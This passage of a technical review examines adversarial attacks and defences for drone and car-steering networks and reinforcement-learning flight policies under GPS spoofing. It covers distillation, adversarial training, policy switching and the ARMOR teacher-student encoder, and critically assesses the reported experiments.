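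The distillation results are consistent with either stored images or a new attack. From λ = 0.1 upwards, the success rate rises with the weight on the activations. Stored images would work better against a student that copies the teacher more closely, but so would a new attack, because a closer copy also has more of the teacher's sensitivity. If Tian and colleagues did reuse stored images, a white-box attacker could achieve a success rate higher than 61.24%.

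### The choice of λ and the missing baseline

Marcello reports results on the attacked images for four positive values of λ and mentions no separate set of images for choosing λ. Picking the best result on the same images used to report it tends to exaggerate its advantage.

The number of attacked images is probably large enough. A success rate of 99.93% requires at least about 1,300, and with that many, the choice of images would shift a result of 61% by only a point or two. Differences between training runs are a more serious concern, because each figure seems to come from a single network and success fell by 35 points when λ rose from 0.05 to 0.1. Training several students at each value would show whether that drop is repeatable. Still, the average over the four values is 78.6%, so distillation would probably have come out ahead on this measure even if Tian and colleagues had picked λ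 at random.

The row for λ = 0, where the student should copy only the outputs, may instead describe the undefended network. Its success rate of 99.93% is identical to that network's, and Deng and colleagues use λ = 0 to denote the original model. If Tian and colleagues followed the same convention, the table has no student trained on outputs alone and can't show whether the activations matter. A second DroNet trained from scratch on ordinary labels would also have been a useful baseline for how much OTA's success varies between undefended networks.

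The defended networks' accuracy on clean images is also missing. A network that ignored the camera and always gave the same outputs would reduce OTA's success rate to zero. The distilled network is presumably far less extreme, but if its outputs vary less than the original's, it might resist the attack better and also steer worse. A developer would need its steering error on clean images to weigh any gain in resistance against any loss in steering accuracy.

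### The same defences on car-steering networks

Deng and colleagues ran a broader comparison on three networks that predict a car's steering angle. The networks are Nvidia's DAVE-2 (6.3 million parameters), Epoch (33.6 million) and an adapted version of the image classifier VGG16 (68.2 million). All three are far larger than DroNet, but their steering errors, between 0.091 and 0.106, are close to DroNet's. Deng and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it moved the steering output by more than 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1.

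They used five attacks:

- IT-FGSM takes five gradient-sign steps and changes each pixel by at most 0.05 in total.
- Opt runs up to 100 optimisation steps for each image.
- AdvGAN trains a separate network to generate the perturbations.
- Opt_uni and AdvGAN_uni are universal versions of the last two, which add the same perturbation to every image.

Adversarial training meant retraining each network separately on images from each attack. The table shows each attack's success rate before and after retraining on that attack.

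| Attack | Epoch | DAVE-2 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT-FGSM | 59.2% → 39.3% | 31.8% → 12.0% | 16.2% → 5.8% |
| Opt | 91.2% → 90.3% | 99.3% → 90.3% | 95.8% → 100% |
| Opt_uni | 99.9% → 100% | 99.9% → 100% | 99.9% → 100% |
| AdvGAN | 99.5% → 99.8% | 99.5% → 99.8% | 98.0% → 99.8% |
| AdvGAN_uni | 99.8% → 99.3% | 96.4% → 89.5% | 96.3% → 91.8% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that adversarial training works to some extent against IT-FGSM and Opt. The table supports this for IT-FGSM, but against Opt only DAVE-2 improved clearly, and VGG16 got worse. Opt is the most similar of the five attacks to OTA, so the small gains against Opt suggest that Tian and colleagues' poor result for adversarial training was not specific to DroNet, at least when the training uses stored images.

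Opt_uni's success rate stayed at 100% after retraining, which is surprising because a network trained on one fixed pattern should be able to learn to ignore it. Most likely, Deng and colleagues computed a new universal pattern for each retrained network, and training on the old pattern gave no protection against the new one.

The retraining had little effect on steering error for clean images. VGG16's error fell from 0.0906 to 0.0788 after training on AdvGAN images, while DAVE-2's rose whichever attack generated the training images, to 0.1162 at worst. The larger networks may have had enough spare capacity to learn the extra images. DroNet has about a twentieth of DAVE-2's parameters, so DAVE-2's increase in error is the more relevant warning for DroNet.

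Deng and colleagues tested distillation with seven values of λ between 0.01 and 10. At λ = 0.1, the value that also worked best on DroNet, IT-FGSM's success rate against Epoch fell from about 60% to about 10%, a much larger drop than adversarial training achieved. Distillation also weakened the Opt attack but did not stop the other three attacks.

Deng and colleagues argue that distillation smooths the gradients, which hinders attacks that follow them for each image, whereas AdvGAN learns which features, such as lane markings, matter for steering. This fits the pattern and is also a warning sign of gradient masking. However, the attacks differ in size as well as method. AdvGAN can change a pixel by up to 0.3, at least six times IT-FGSM's limit, so the distilled networks may have withstood small changes and failed against large ones. Separating the two explanations would require an experiment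 with the same limit for every attack.

According to *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025), distillation is weak against adaptive attacks but could be useful against universal perturbations and black-box noise. Deng and colleagues' results give little support to using it against universal perturbations, since both universal attacks kept working. However, their attacker computed the patterns with full access to the network, and patterns made without that access might be less effective.

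Perturbations computed on one driving network succeeded against another only about 4% of the time on average, although one combination reached 30%. Deng and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep a network's details secret. This advice can't be applied to DroNet, because Loquercio and colleagues have already released its trained weights to the public.

They also recommend combining defences, but some combinations add little. Monitoring the graphics processor for unusual activity reliably catches only IT-FGSM and Opt, the same two attacks that distillation weakens. Feature squeezing adds more. It reduces the image's colour depth or smooths it, and raises an alarm if the steering output changes too much. At the best setting, it detected 78% of attacks with 5% false alarms. Deng and colleagues did not test an attack designed to get past feature squeezing, because the known one took 20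 to 30 seconds even for a small image of a digit.

### Output changes and crashes

These success rates don't measure crashes. At τ = 0.25, a successful attack on DroNet might turn the drone by 22.5 degrees if the change persists, and make it hit a wall. But an attack also succeeds if it raises the predicted collision probability by 0.25, which only slows the drone, lowering the commanded speed by 17.5% of the maximum after one frame.

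Loquercio and colleagues used a measure closer to what matters in flight, the average distance the drone covered before it stopped or hit something. On three outdoor courses, DroNet averaged 52, 68 and 245 metres, compared with 20 to 28 metres for flying straight ahead. Repeating these flights with a defended network, with and without an attack, would show how much the defence helps under attack and any distance lost when there is no attack. In *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, the attacker also has a physical aim, to minimise the distance between the drone and a chosen position.

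Errors in physical units are easier to interpret, even without a flight test. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked the network that OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, uses to estimate the distance to the car ahead. When that car was within 20 metres, a version of PGD with adaptive step sizes caused an average error of 34.45 metres, compared with 0.30 metres for random noise. At longer range, where the car takes up less of the image, the attack caused average errors between 8 and 9 metres.

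Chen and colleagues also found that a defence can do more harm than the attack, which a single success rate would not have shown. A defence that randomly resizes or pads the image, or adds noise to it, cut the attack's error within 20 metres from 34.45 to 5.04 metres. Between 60 and 80 metres, the same defence turned an error of 8.49 metres into one of 21.25 metres in the opposite direction. With only random noise in the image, the defence raised the error at that range from 0.14 to 24.18 metres.

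### Choosing a defence by the strength of the attack

A single fixed defence has to handle clean inputs, weak attacks and strong attacks. *DPAD* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead chooses among several networks while the drone is flying. It protects networks that predict a drone's trajectory and state from a series of past measurements rather than from camera images.

DPAD first estimates how strongly an attacker has perturbed the input. Adding features from a Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as a combination of bell curves, raised the estimate's $R^2$ (the share of the variation in perturbation strength that it explains) from 0.685 to 0.943. DPAD then passes the input to a sub-model suited to that strength, or to the original network if that seems the better choice. This should avoid much of the usual loss of accuracy on clean data.

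On the UAV_Delivery dataset, Xu and colleagues report that DPAD cut prediction errors by about 80% under "hybrid" attacks and kept accuracy high on clean samples. This does not show that DPAD is better than distillation, because the 80% measures how much the error shrank, while Tian and colleagues' success rates measure how often an error passes a threshold. The two methods also protect different kinds of network.

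DPAD takes 2.744 milliseconds per sample, so it can make about 364 predictions a second. That is easily fast enough for a navigation policy that acts ten times a second, but slightly too slow for ArduPilot's 400 Hz attitude controllers.

The estimator is also a new target. An attacker who knows how it works could search for a perturbation that causes a large prediction error but appears weak, so that DPAD selects the original, undefended network. A white-box test of DPAD would have to optimise the perturbation against the estimator and the sub-models together.

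## Adversarial training of reinforcement-learning flight policies

Tian and colleagues attacked DroNet one image at a time. A flight policy acts many times during a flight, so the harm from one false observation depends partly on what the policy observes afterwards. Suppose a drone is flying at 10 metres per second and an attack turns it 5 degrees off course. After one second, the drone is 0.9 metres off its path, and a policy that now receives accurate observations can steer back. If the error lasts for 20 seconds, the drone is 17 metres off.

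An attack on a steering network maximises the error of one output, whereas an attack on a policy tries to minimise the sum of future rewards. The harm from a wrong turn therefore depends on where it happens as well as how large it is, since a small one beside a building can end the flight and a large one in open sky may have almost no effect.

Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, derive a limit on the accumulated loss. Suppose an attacker falsifies each future observation with probability $R$, and each false observation costs at most $c$ in expected future reward. With a discount factor $\gamma$, which gives later rewards less weight, the total expected loss is at most

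$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^k R\,c = \frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\,c \qquad\text{with}\qquad c = Q_{\max}\sqrt{2B}$$

$Q_{\max}$ is the largest possible magnitude of the value $Q$. $B$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy's action probabilities for the true observation and for the false one. Training can lower $B$ by teaching the policy to respond similarly to both observations. However, the limit is loose. At $\gamma = 0.99$, $R = 0.1$ and $B = 0.02$, it is about $2Q_{\max}$, which is already the largest possible difference between two values in $[-Q_{\max}, Q_{\max}]$. The formula can guide training, but evidence of safe flight has to come from experiments.

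### Observation, force and action adversaries

Adversarial training of a policy needs an adversary that makes the flight harder. Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied one that falsifies the policy's observations. At each step, the adversary replaces the true state $s_t$ with an observation $\hat s_t$ from an allowed set $B(s_t)$. The policy acts on the false observation, but the drone moves from its true state:

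$$\hat s_t \in B(s_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(\hat s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

*Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025) describes the defence that goes with this model. The defence adds a penalty to the training loss when the policy's action on a false observation differs from its action on the true one. Checking every observation in the set is impossible, so one version uses a convex relaxation to calculate an upper limit on how far the network's output can move.

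Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains a second network, the adversary, to push on the vehicle. The policy first trains against a fixed adversary, learning to collect as much reward as possible despite the pushes. The policy is then fixed while the adversary learns to reduce that reward, and the cycle repeats. A limit on the adversary's force keeps the task possible.

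Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on simulated robots that walk, swim or balance a pendulum. They treated the differences between a simulator and the real world as extra forces, so a policy that withstands the worst pushes should also cope with incorrect mass or friction. For a drone, the closest counterpart to these pushes is a gust of wind. The policy's sensors stay accurate throughout, so RARL prepares it for spoofing only indirectly. Dash and colleagues argue that existing safe reinforcement-learning methods are ineffective against sensor attacks. The next section compares RARL's scores with those of their policy, ARMOR.

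A third adversary controls a share $\alpha$ of each action:

$$a_t = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{agent}}(s_t) + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{adv}}(s_t)$$

Suppose −1 means full left and +1 means full right. If the policy commands full left while the adversary commands full right, the drone executes −0.8 at $\alpha = 0.1$, still a hard left turn, but only −0.2 at $\alpha = 0.4$. In a related version, the adversary replaces the whole action with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

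Panda and colleagues expect training against this adversary to help against false observations too, because it tends to produce more cautious and stable policies. This is reasonable, since a false observation does harm by changing the action, but the training covers only changes of up to $\alpha$ times the executed action's full range. Hickling and colleagues counted their attack on depth images as successful only if it changed the yaw rate by a third of its range, so training would need an $\alpha$ of at least one third to cover such an attack.

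| Adversary | What it changes | What the policy observes next | Closest physical counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | The policy's input | Possibly another false observation | Sensor spoofing |
| Force | The vehicle's motion | The true result | Wind, or errors in the simulator |
| Share of the action | The command | The true result | Faulty motors or altered commands |

### The max–min objective and the cost of a strong adversary

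All three adversaries fit the same objective. The policy has parameters $\theta$ and the adversary has parameters $\omega$:

$$\max_{\theta}\,\min_{\omega}\; J(\theta,\omega), \qquad J(\theta,\omega) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1} r_t\Bigr]$$

When the policy receives a reward $r_t$, the adversary receives $-r_t$. This is the min-max problem of adversarial training with the signs reversed, because the policy maximises a reward, whereas a vision network minimises an error.

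An adversary can learn to exploit any single fixed policy. Panda and colleagues therefore define the problem over probability distributions of policies and adversaries. They also add random noise to each gradient step, which helps training escape points where neither network can improve by a small change. *Action robust reinforcement learning for air mobility deconfliction against conflict induced spoofing* (Panda and Guo, 2024) had already applied this kind of training to drones. It reports more conflict-free paths and fewer conflicts on average than existing reinforcement-learning methods.

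A stronger adversary makes training harder. Panda and colleagues trained policies with $\alpha$ at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, running each setting ten times. As $\alpha$ rose, the reward per episode fell noticeably and varied more. The whole distribution of rewards from the last 100 episodes also moved lower and spread out. Panda and Guo (2025), in *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, found the same widening at the same four settings.

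These curves overstate how much robust training reduces performance in ordinary flight, because the adversary was still active when they were measured. At $\alpha = 0.4$, it can cancel most of a command, so even an excellent policy would score lower. Flying each trained policy with the adversary switched off would separate the effect of training from the effect of the interference.

### From training perturbations to spoofed positions

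None of these adversaries transmits a false GPS signal. Training against them protects a drone from spoofing only if three premises hold:

1. The training perturbations cover the readings that spoofing produces.
2. A low training loss on those readings means that the drone flies safely.
3. The real attack stays within the training budget.

The coverage premise is plausible for a single reading. Panda and colleagues' policy observes three vectors, nine numbers in total: the destination relative to the drone, the nearest obstacle relative to the drone, and the obstacle's velocity. A false GPS position shifts the first two vectors by the same amount and does not change the third. An observation adversary with a budget of $\varepsilon$ can shift each of the nine numbers separately, so it can reproduce the effect of any GPS offset smaller than $\varepsilon$.

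A spoofed receiver, however, can give false readings for the rest of the flight, while Panda and colleagues' training models an attack that ends after one step. When their program computes the value of an action taken on a false observation, its formula uses an unperturbed observation for the next step.

Zongo and colleagues' experiment has the same gap. They simulated delivery drones on two fixed routes that cross and later merge. Each drone broadcasts its GPS position to the others and avoids them only by speeding up or slowing down by 5 knots. At each one-second step, the adversary replaces the true traffic picture with probability $R$, using

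$$\hat s = s - \kappa \odot \operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla V(s)\bigr)$$

$V(s)$ is the expected sum of future rewards, and $\kappa$ lists the largest offset allowed for each input, such as 60 metres for each position coordinate. The formula is the fast gradient sign method with a separate limit for each input. It approximates the worst case, and the upper bound on its approximation error grows with the square of the offset, so the bound is 3,600 times larger for 60 metres than for 1 metre.

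Zongo and colleagues let the adversary shift each aircraft's apparent position by up to 60 metres along each axis, a limit they chose from measurements of GPS errors between tall buildings. If the adversary shifts two aircraft in opposite directions along both axes, their apparent separation can be wrong by 170 metres. The study counts an approach within 100 metres as a near mid-air collision.

The policy trained without perturbations had almost no near-collisions up to $R = 0.25$, and the robust policy had almost none up to $R = 0.35$. At $R = 0.95$, the former averaged about 18 near-collisions per simulated episode and the robust policy about 5. The two policies were about equally safe without attacks. The robust policy was trained with one penalty for acting differently on true and false observations, and another for departing from the original policy on true observations. A policy trained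 with only the first penalty had frequent near-collisions even without an attack.

The test used the same kind of attacks as training. At $R = 0.35$, the chance of ten false observations in a row is about 1 in 36,000, so the policy almost always receives a true observation of the traffic again within a few seconds. An autopilot's filter is also designed to reject errors like sudden 60-metre jumps, whereas PX4 accepted a steady drift of about 1 metre per second in Jung and colleagues' simulation. The result is therefore good evidence about brief, large errors but much weaker evidence about slow, lasting ones.

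Slow drift also undermines the budget premise. At 1 metre per second, an attacker would use up a 60-metre budget in a minute.

A policy's reward combines several aims, so it does not measure safety alone. In Panda and colleagues' environment, the drone loses reward at every step in proportion to its distance from the destination, so long flights score badly even if they are safe. As printed, the collision term is −1 at the edge of an obstacle's zone and 0 at its centre, so the penalty shrinks as the drone flies deeper into the zone. This may be a misprint, but it is another reason to count conflicts directly, as Zongo and colleagues did. They did not report how long the flights took, so it is unclear whether the robust policy was slower.

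### The curriculum study

Panda and colleagues trained flight policies on perturbations and tested them against spoofing to see whether the robustness transferred. They first posted the study in June 2025 as *Curriculum-Guided Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for Secure UAV Deconfliction under Observation-Space Attacks* and revised it in 2026. The results below come from the revision.

The simulated drone flies to a destination about 12.8 distance units away, past moving obstacles that broadcast their positions. The policy outputs three numbers that set how strongly the destination attracts the drone, how strongly obstacles repel it, and in which direction it passes them. A formula turns these numbers into a velocity. The simulation has no motors, autopilot or Kalman filter.

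Training starts from a policy that has already learned to fly with an action adversary at $\alpha = 0.1$. It then perturbs the observations with ten-step PGD over 13 stages, raising $\varepsilon$ from 2.0 to 5.0 in increments of 0.25. The gradients come from an undefended policy, so the perturbations do not adapt to the policy being trained. As with the stored perturbations used on vision networks, good results against these perturbations do not rule out a stronger attack aimed at the finished policy.

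A network that trains on ever stronger perturbations can forget what it learned earlier. To prevent this, Panda and colleagues track the temporal-difference (TD) error, the gap between a value estimate and a slightly better-informed one made a step later:

$$\text{TD} = r_t + \gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) - Q(s_t,a_t)$$

If the value network predicts −9, the next reward is −1, and the discounted value of the next state is −9.9, then the TD error is −1.9, meaning the prediction was 1.9 too high.

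At each stage, the program compares a batch of squared, rescaled errors under the current perturbations with a batch from the previous stage. It sorts both lists and averages the absolute differences between matching entries, which gives the Wasserstein-1 distance. For example, the lists 0, 1, 2 and 1, 3, 5 differ by 1, 2 and 3, so the distance is 2. The program adjusts the value network to reduce this distance and then updates the policy.

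Matching the lists keeps the value network from changing abruptly, but it does not make individual estimates correct. Swapping two states' errors would leave the sorted lists unchanged. Panda and colleagues use no other loss for the value network during these stages, so nothing trains each estimate towards its own target.

#### A constant false offset

In the main test, the drone's GPS position was wrong by a constant amount for the whole flight. Panda and colleagues ran 100 test episodes with varying numbers of obstacles. The curriculum policy completed 99–100% of missions. The undefended policy completed far fewer, but still more than the best of the other robust policies, which completed 20–24%. Three robust methods failed almost every time: Zhang and colleagues' penalty, training against a shared action, and a meta-learning method that trains on several perturbation strengths.

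A mission counted as complete if the drone arrived within 500 steps. Panda and colleagues warn that this does not measure whether the flight was free of collisions or conflicts. A drone that flew through an obstacle's safety zone could still count as a success.

A policy that receives only the false position cannot correct a constant offset, because a drone actually at that position would produce the same observations. The spoofed drone will miss its destination by the offset. An arrival rate near 100% therefore suggests that the offset was small enough for the drone to be counted as having arrived. Alternatively, the simulator may have used the true position to calculate the pull towards the destination. The equations use the same symbol for the drone's true and spoofed positions.

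The study reports the size of the offset only for the follow-up tests, where it was 0.05 units. That is about 0.4% of the distance to the destination and a tenth of the 0.5-unit range within which the policy earns its arrival bonus. An error this small should hardly disturb a policy that otherwise works, so if the main test used a similar offset, the other policies' failures are harder to explain than the curriculum policy's success. Some of these policies may have failed even without spoofing, but the study gives no completion rates for flights without it.

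Zhang and colleagues' method had trained with a budget of 4.0, so an offset of 0.05 would have been far inside it. A budget that covers the offset is clearly not enough to protect the policy, and this one may have been too large. The training algorithm takes the mean and standard deviation of the observations as inputs, which suggests that the budget, $\varepsilon$, is measured in standard deviations. A budget of 4 would then train the policy to choose nearly the same action almost wherever the drone was, so the drone could hardly reach its destination. Similarly, a large pixel budget can favour a steering model that ignores the camera.

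The methods also differed in how much training they received. The meta-learning policy trained for 100 episodes, and the study gives both 40 and 100 as the number of episodes for Zhang and colleagues' method. The curriculum policy in this comparison was saved when $\varepsilon$ had reached 4.0, nine stages after its initial training. The full 13 stages took 2.35 hours. A fairer comparison would give every method the same number of training flights.

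The curriculum policy's advantage over its starting policy is more convincing. With an offset of 0.05 and eight moving obstacles, the starting policy had the most conflicts on average over 100 episodes, and its conflict count varied most between flights. Policies saved at $\varepsilon = 3.0$, 4.0 and 5.0 averaged fewer conflicts, and their averages were similar. Panda and colleagues chose the policy from $\varepsilon = 4.0$ because its conflict count had the lowest median and varied least.

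A spoofing test helped select the policy, so spoofing was not entirely new to the method. The effect is probably small, because the three candidates had similar averages. Another training run might give different results, since Panda and colleagues leave independently trained seeds to future work.

Raising $\varepsilon$ in smaller steps between stages also worked better, with steps of 0.25 giving higher and steadier rewards than steps of 1.0 or 2.0. But larger steps cover the same range in fewer stages, only four for steps of 1.0 and two for steps of 2.0. If each stage had the same number of episodes, the policies with larger steps trained much less.

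#### A false position that hides obstacles

The second spoofing attack moves the drone's apparent position away from the nearest obstacle. If an obstacle is 3 metres to the east and the attacker shifts the apparent position 2 metres to the west, the gap appears to be 5 metres and the policy is less likely to turn the drone away. The attack starts only when the drone comes close to an obstacle.

Panda and colleagues limited the false offset to 8 metres, its rate of change to 1.2 and its acceleration to 0.85. If the units are metres and seconds, the full offset takes at least 7 seconds to build up, and the drift is about as slow as the one PX4 accepted.

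Most policies still reached the destination, so Panda and colleagues compared rewards and flight times. The curriculum policy earned the highest rewards at every traffic level. Its median flight took up to 22% fewer steps than the best of the other robust policies.

They also compared the smallest gap the policy observed with the smallest true gap. The difference was lowest for the curriculum policy, which they interpret as evidence that it perceived the danger more accurately. But the policy has no position estimate of its own, and the attacker alone sets the error in its input. The attack weakens as the drone moves away from obstacles, so a policy that keeps its distance or finishes sooner will show a smaller difference, which may well reflect good flying rather than better perception. They do not report the number of conflicts under this attack, which would show more directly whether the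 drone was safe.

#### The guarantee for unseen attacks

Panda and colleagues also offer a theorem about attacks that never appeared in training. It limits how much the expected return, the sum of rewards over a flight, can change between the last training stage and an unseen attack:

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\text{return under attack}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{return at last stage}]\,\bigr| \le C\,\delta$$

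Here $\delta$ is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the TD errors in the two cases, and $C$ is a constant. The idea is attractive because a developer would only need to know how an attack affects the value network's errors, not how the attack works.

One step of the proof wrongly assumes that if two situations produce similar TD errors, the drone's states must also be similar. The standard inequality shows only the converse, that similar states produce similar errors, provided the errors change smoothly with the state. Very different states can have the same error because the calculation reduces nine observed numbers to one. For example, a drone on a clear course and a drone about to hit something could both have a TD error of zero if the value network had predicted both outcomes correctly.

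Panda and colleagues also report no value of $\delta$ for either spoofing attack, so the theorem would not give a numerical guarantee for these tests even if the proof were sound. The case for transfer to spoofing depends on the simulated flights.

### Switching between policies

The curriculum produces one policy for all conditions, while another approach keeps several and chooses among them during flight. Havens and two co-authors (2018) proposed an early version with separate sub-policies for normal conditions and for attacks. Panda and Guo extended the idea to drones, using one undefended policy and four robust ones trained at $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.4.

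The best $\alpha$ depended on both the attack and the measure used to compare policies. Under attack at $\varepsilon = 1.0$, the policy trained at $\alpha = 0.2$ had value estimates closest to those of the undefended policy in normal flight. At higher attack strengths, the policy trained at $\alpha = 0.3$ was closest. The curriculum study compared TD errors instead and found that the policy trained at $\alpha = 0.1$ held up best among the robust policies.

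The switching method uses Thompson sampling to choose among policies whose chances of success are unknown. If $d_k$ is the shift for policy $k$ and $d_{\min}$ is the smallest shift, policy $k$ succeeds in a trial with probability proportional to $d_{\min}/d_k$. A policy with twice the smallest shift succeeds half as often as the best one. The program records each policy's successes and failures, draws a random score for each policy from a distribution based on its record, and uses the policy with the highest score. It mostly selects policies that have done well but sometimes tries the others.

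Attack strength can change during a flight, so the program multiplies the weight of every old record by 0.8 at each step. The records' total weight never exceeds that of five trials. This lets the program react quickly, but five trials are too few to identify the best policy reliably. Panda and Guo present a theorem that the program eventually selects the best policy with certainty, but the theorem cannot hold with a fixed discount factor of 0.8.

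They call the method antifragile, meaning that it improves under attack instead of just surviving. They conclude in their proof that the expected reward keeps rising with time, even in the limit. But the reward would level off if the program settled on the best available policy. The method can recover from a poor initial choice, which is useful, but it cannot do better than the best policy in its set.

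In the June 2025 version of the study, Panda and Guo tested the method with four moving obstacles and 50-step PGD attacks on the observations. Switching raised the average reward by 50%. It also produced about 5% more conflict-free flights than plain adversarial training, and about 10% more than training with the adversary that takes over whole actions at random.

The 5% gain is small for a test of this size. If about 80 of 100 flights are free of conflicts, chance alone typically produces a difference of nearly 6 flights between two equally good policies. The comparison also favoured switching, because the plain adversarial policy had trained only at $\varepsilon = 1.0$, while the switching program was prepared for strengths up to 2.5.

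With plain adversarial training, the number of conflicts varied less from flight to flight than with switching, but rewards were lower. Panda and Guo conclude that plain adversarial training makes flights safer but their paths less efficient, and that the longer routes leave the drone more exposed to other attacks. The policy with the higher reward is not necessarily better, since a delivery company might accept a slower route in return for fewer conflicts.

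They also tested spoofing by adding a random offset of 0.04 to 0.06 units to the drone's position at every step. Switching earned the highest reward, and the two policies trained against action adversaries did notably worse. This agrees with the curriculum study, where both also did badly under a constant offset. The spoofing results include only rewards, so they do not show whether switching prevented conflicts.

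The method is also difficult to use on a real drone, because calculating the shift in a policy's value estimates requires both accurate and false observations. A simulator has both, but a drone under attack has only the false ones. Stored values from earlier flights could serve as a reference, although heavy traffic or an unfamiliar route might shift the estimates just as an attack does.

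## Teacher-student training with knowledge of the attack

Privileged teacher-student training also relies on information available only in a simulator, but uses it before the drone takes off. A teacher network trains with this information, and a student network then learns to reproduce the teacher's internal state from onboard data alone.

Dash and colleagues built their flight policy, ARMOR, in this way to withstand sensor attacks. It has two encoders, a teacher and a student, which are networks that compress their input into 20 numbers called the latent state. Only the teacher receives a description of the attack. The latent state is the policy's only input, so a false reading can affect the policy only through an encoder.

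ARMOR's design departed from adversarial training. Dash's *Software solutions for mitigating physical attacks against robotic autonomous vehicles* presents it directly after SpecGuard, an earlier defence that combined adversarial training with safety rules such as staying out of restricted zones.

### The teacher encoder

At each step, the teacher encoder receives the drone's twelve state numbers, $o_t$, and the privileged information, $x_t$. $x_t$ consists of the attacked sensor, the corrupted quantities, the size of the bias and the duration of the attack. In one example, $x_t$ describes a GPS attack with a bias of −5 metres along the x-axis. If the measured x-coordinate is 7 metres, subtracting the bias gives a true value of 12 metres.

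The encoder belongs to a variational autoencoder. It outputs a mean and a variance for the latent state, and a second network, the decoder, tries to rebuild the encoder's input from them. A further output predicts the type of attack. The loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}$$

The reconstruction term makes the latent state retain both the reading and the bias, because the decoder has to rebuild them from it. The Kullback–Leibler term keeps the distribution of latent values close to a standard normal, so that similar situations tend to have similar latent states. The third term penalises wrong predictions of the attack type.

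This loss does not require the latent state to contain the true position itself, so the policy must learn to combine the reading with the bias. It learns this through reinforcement learning, using a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization.

The policy also receives the latent variance. Dash and colleagues expect this to help during slow or unfamiliar attacks, because the policy can adjust its commands when the variance is high. They do not report how the variance behaved in such attacks. The benefit is uncertain, because a network can produce a wrong estimate with low variance when an input is unlike any in its training data.

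### The student encoder

The student encoder receives $H_t$, the state numbers from the previous 200 steps. It is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and retains information from earlier steps. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{student}} = \underbrace{\|l_t - \bar l_t\|^2}_{\text{latent state}} + \underbrace{\|\pi(l_t) - \pi(\bar l_t)\|^2}_{\text{action}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}}_{\text{attack type}}$$

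$l_t$ is the latent state that the student computes from $H_t$, $\bar l_t$ is the teacher's, and $\pi(\cdot)$ is the policy's action for a given latent state. The first term pulls the student's latent state towards the teacher's, and the second penalises any difference between the resulting actions. The second term is useful because the policy may be more sensitive to some components of the latent state than to others. An error of 0.1 in one component adds 0.01 to the first term, but if it changes a command by 0.5, it adds 0.25 to the second.

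The policy's parameters stay fixed during this stage. In flight, the student encoder takes the teacher encoder's place and the policy continues as before.

Dash and colleagues adapted this scheme from *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020). In that paper, the teacher controlled a simulated four-legged robot and received the shape of the ground, its friction and the forces on the feet, while the student had to work from a history of joint and inertial readings. The student's policy received current readings as well as a latent state, whereas ARMOR's policy receives only the latent state. Dash and colleagues argue that adding raw readings could weaken the protection. This is plausible, since a policy with direct access to a false GPS position might learn to rely on it, but they did not test a version with both inputs.

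The two studies may also differ in how they collected the student's training data. Lee and colleagues let the student control the simulated robot and had the teacher supply the correct output for every state the robot reached, so the training data included states caused by the student's own mistakes. Dash and colleagues do not specify whether the sensor histories came from the teacher's flights or the student's. If they used only the teacher's flights, the student was not trained to recover from its own errors.

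### How this differs from defensive distillation

In defensive distillation, the student receives the same images as the teacher and learns the teacher's class probabilities at a high softmax temperature, so an exact copy would keep all of the teacher's weaknesses. In ARMOR, the student learns an estimate of the drone's true situation. The training is meant to teach the student to work out the effects of the attack from sensor data alone, and a student that matched the teacher exactly would have done so.

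*Unifying distillation and privileged information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) formally distinguishes ordinary distillation from training with a privileged teacher. Each training example has an ordinary input $x$, a teacher's input $x^\star$ and a correct answer $y$. In ordinary distillation $x^\star = x$, whereas a privileged teacher's $x^\star$ contains information the student never receives. In the paper's medical example, $x$ is an image of a biopsy and $x^\star$ is an oncologist's report on it. The paper's method uses softened probabilities in both cases, so a temperature alone does not make a method defensive distillation. ARMOR has no temperature, and its student copies a latent state and actions.

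ARMOR also differs from adversarial training in how it generates simulated attacks. Dash and colleagues used RAVAGE, a tool that produces biases of a chosen size, duration and pattern, and did not search for the bias that would most harm the current policy. This saves computation, but it leaves ARMOR untested against white-box attacks. An attacker with the student encoder's parameters could search for a sequence of false readings that the encoder processes incorrectly, just as FNA searches for harmful pixels.

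### What a sensor history can reveal

Suppose one drone hovers at $x = 12$ metres with a GPS bias of −5 metres, while another hovers at $x = 7$ metres with no bias. Both record a steady position of 7 metres and a speed of zero. The teacher encoder receives the bias, so it can distinguish the two situations, but the student encoder cannot.

If two situations produce identical observations for the student but different actions from the teacher, no amount of training lets the student match the teacher in both. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, describe this as an irreducible imitation gap. A student trained on squared error learns the average of the teacher's answers. If the two hovering drones were equally common in training and the student had to output a position, it would output 9.5 metres and be 2.5 metres off for each. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive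 Insubordination* (2020) gives the example of a robot on a line whose goal is at one end or the other. A teacher given the goal's location always heads straight for it, while a student that cannot observe either end learns to go left half the time and right half the time.

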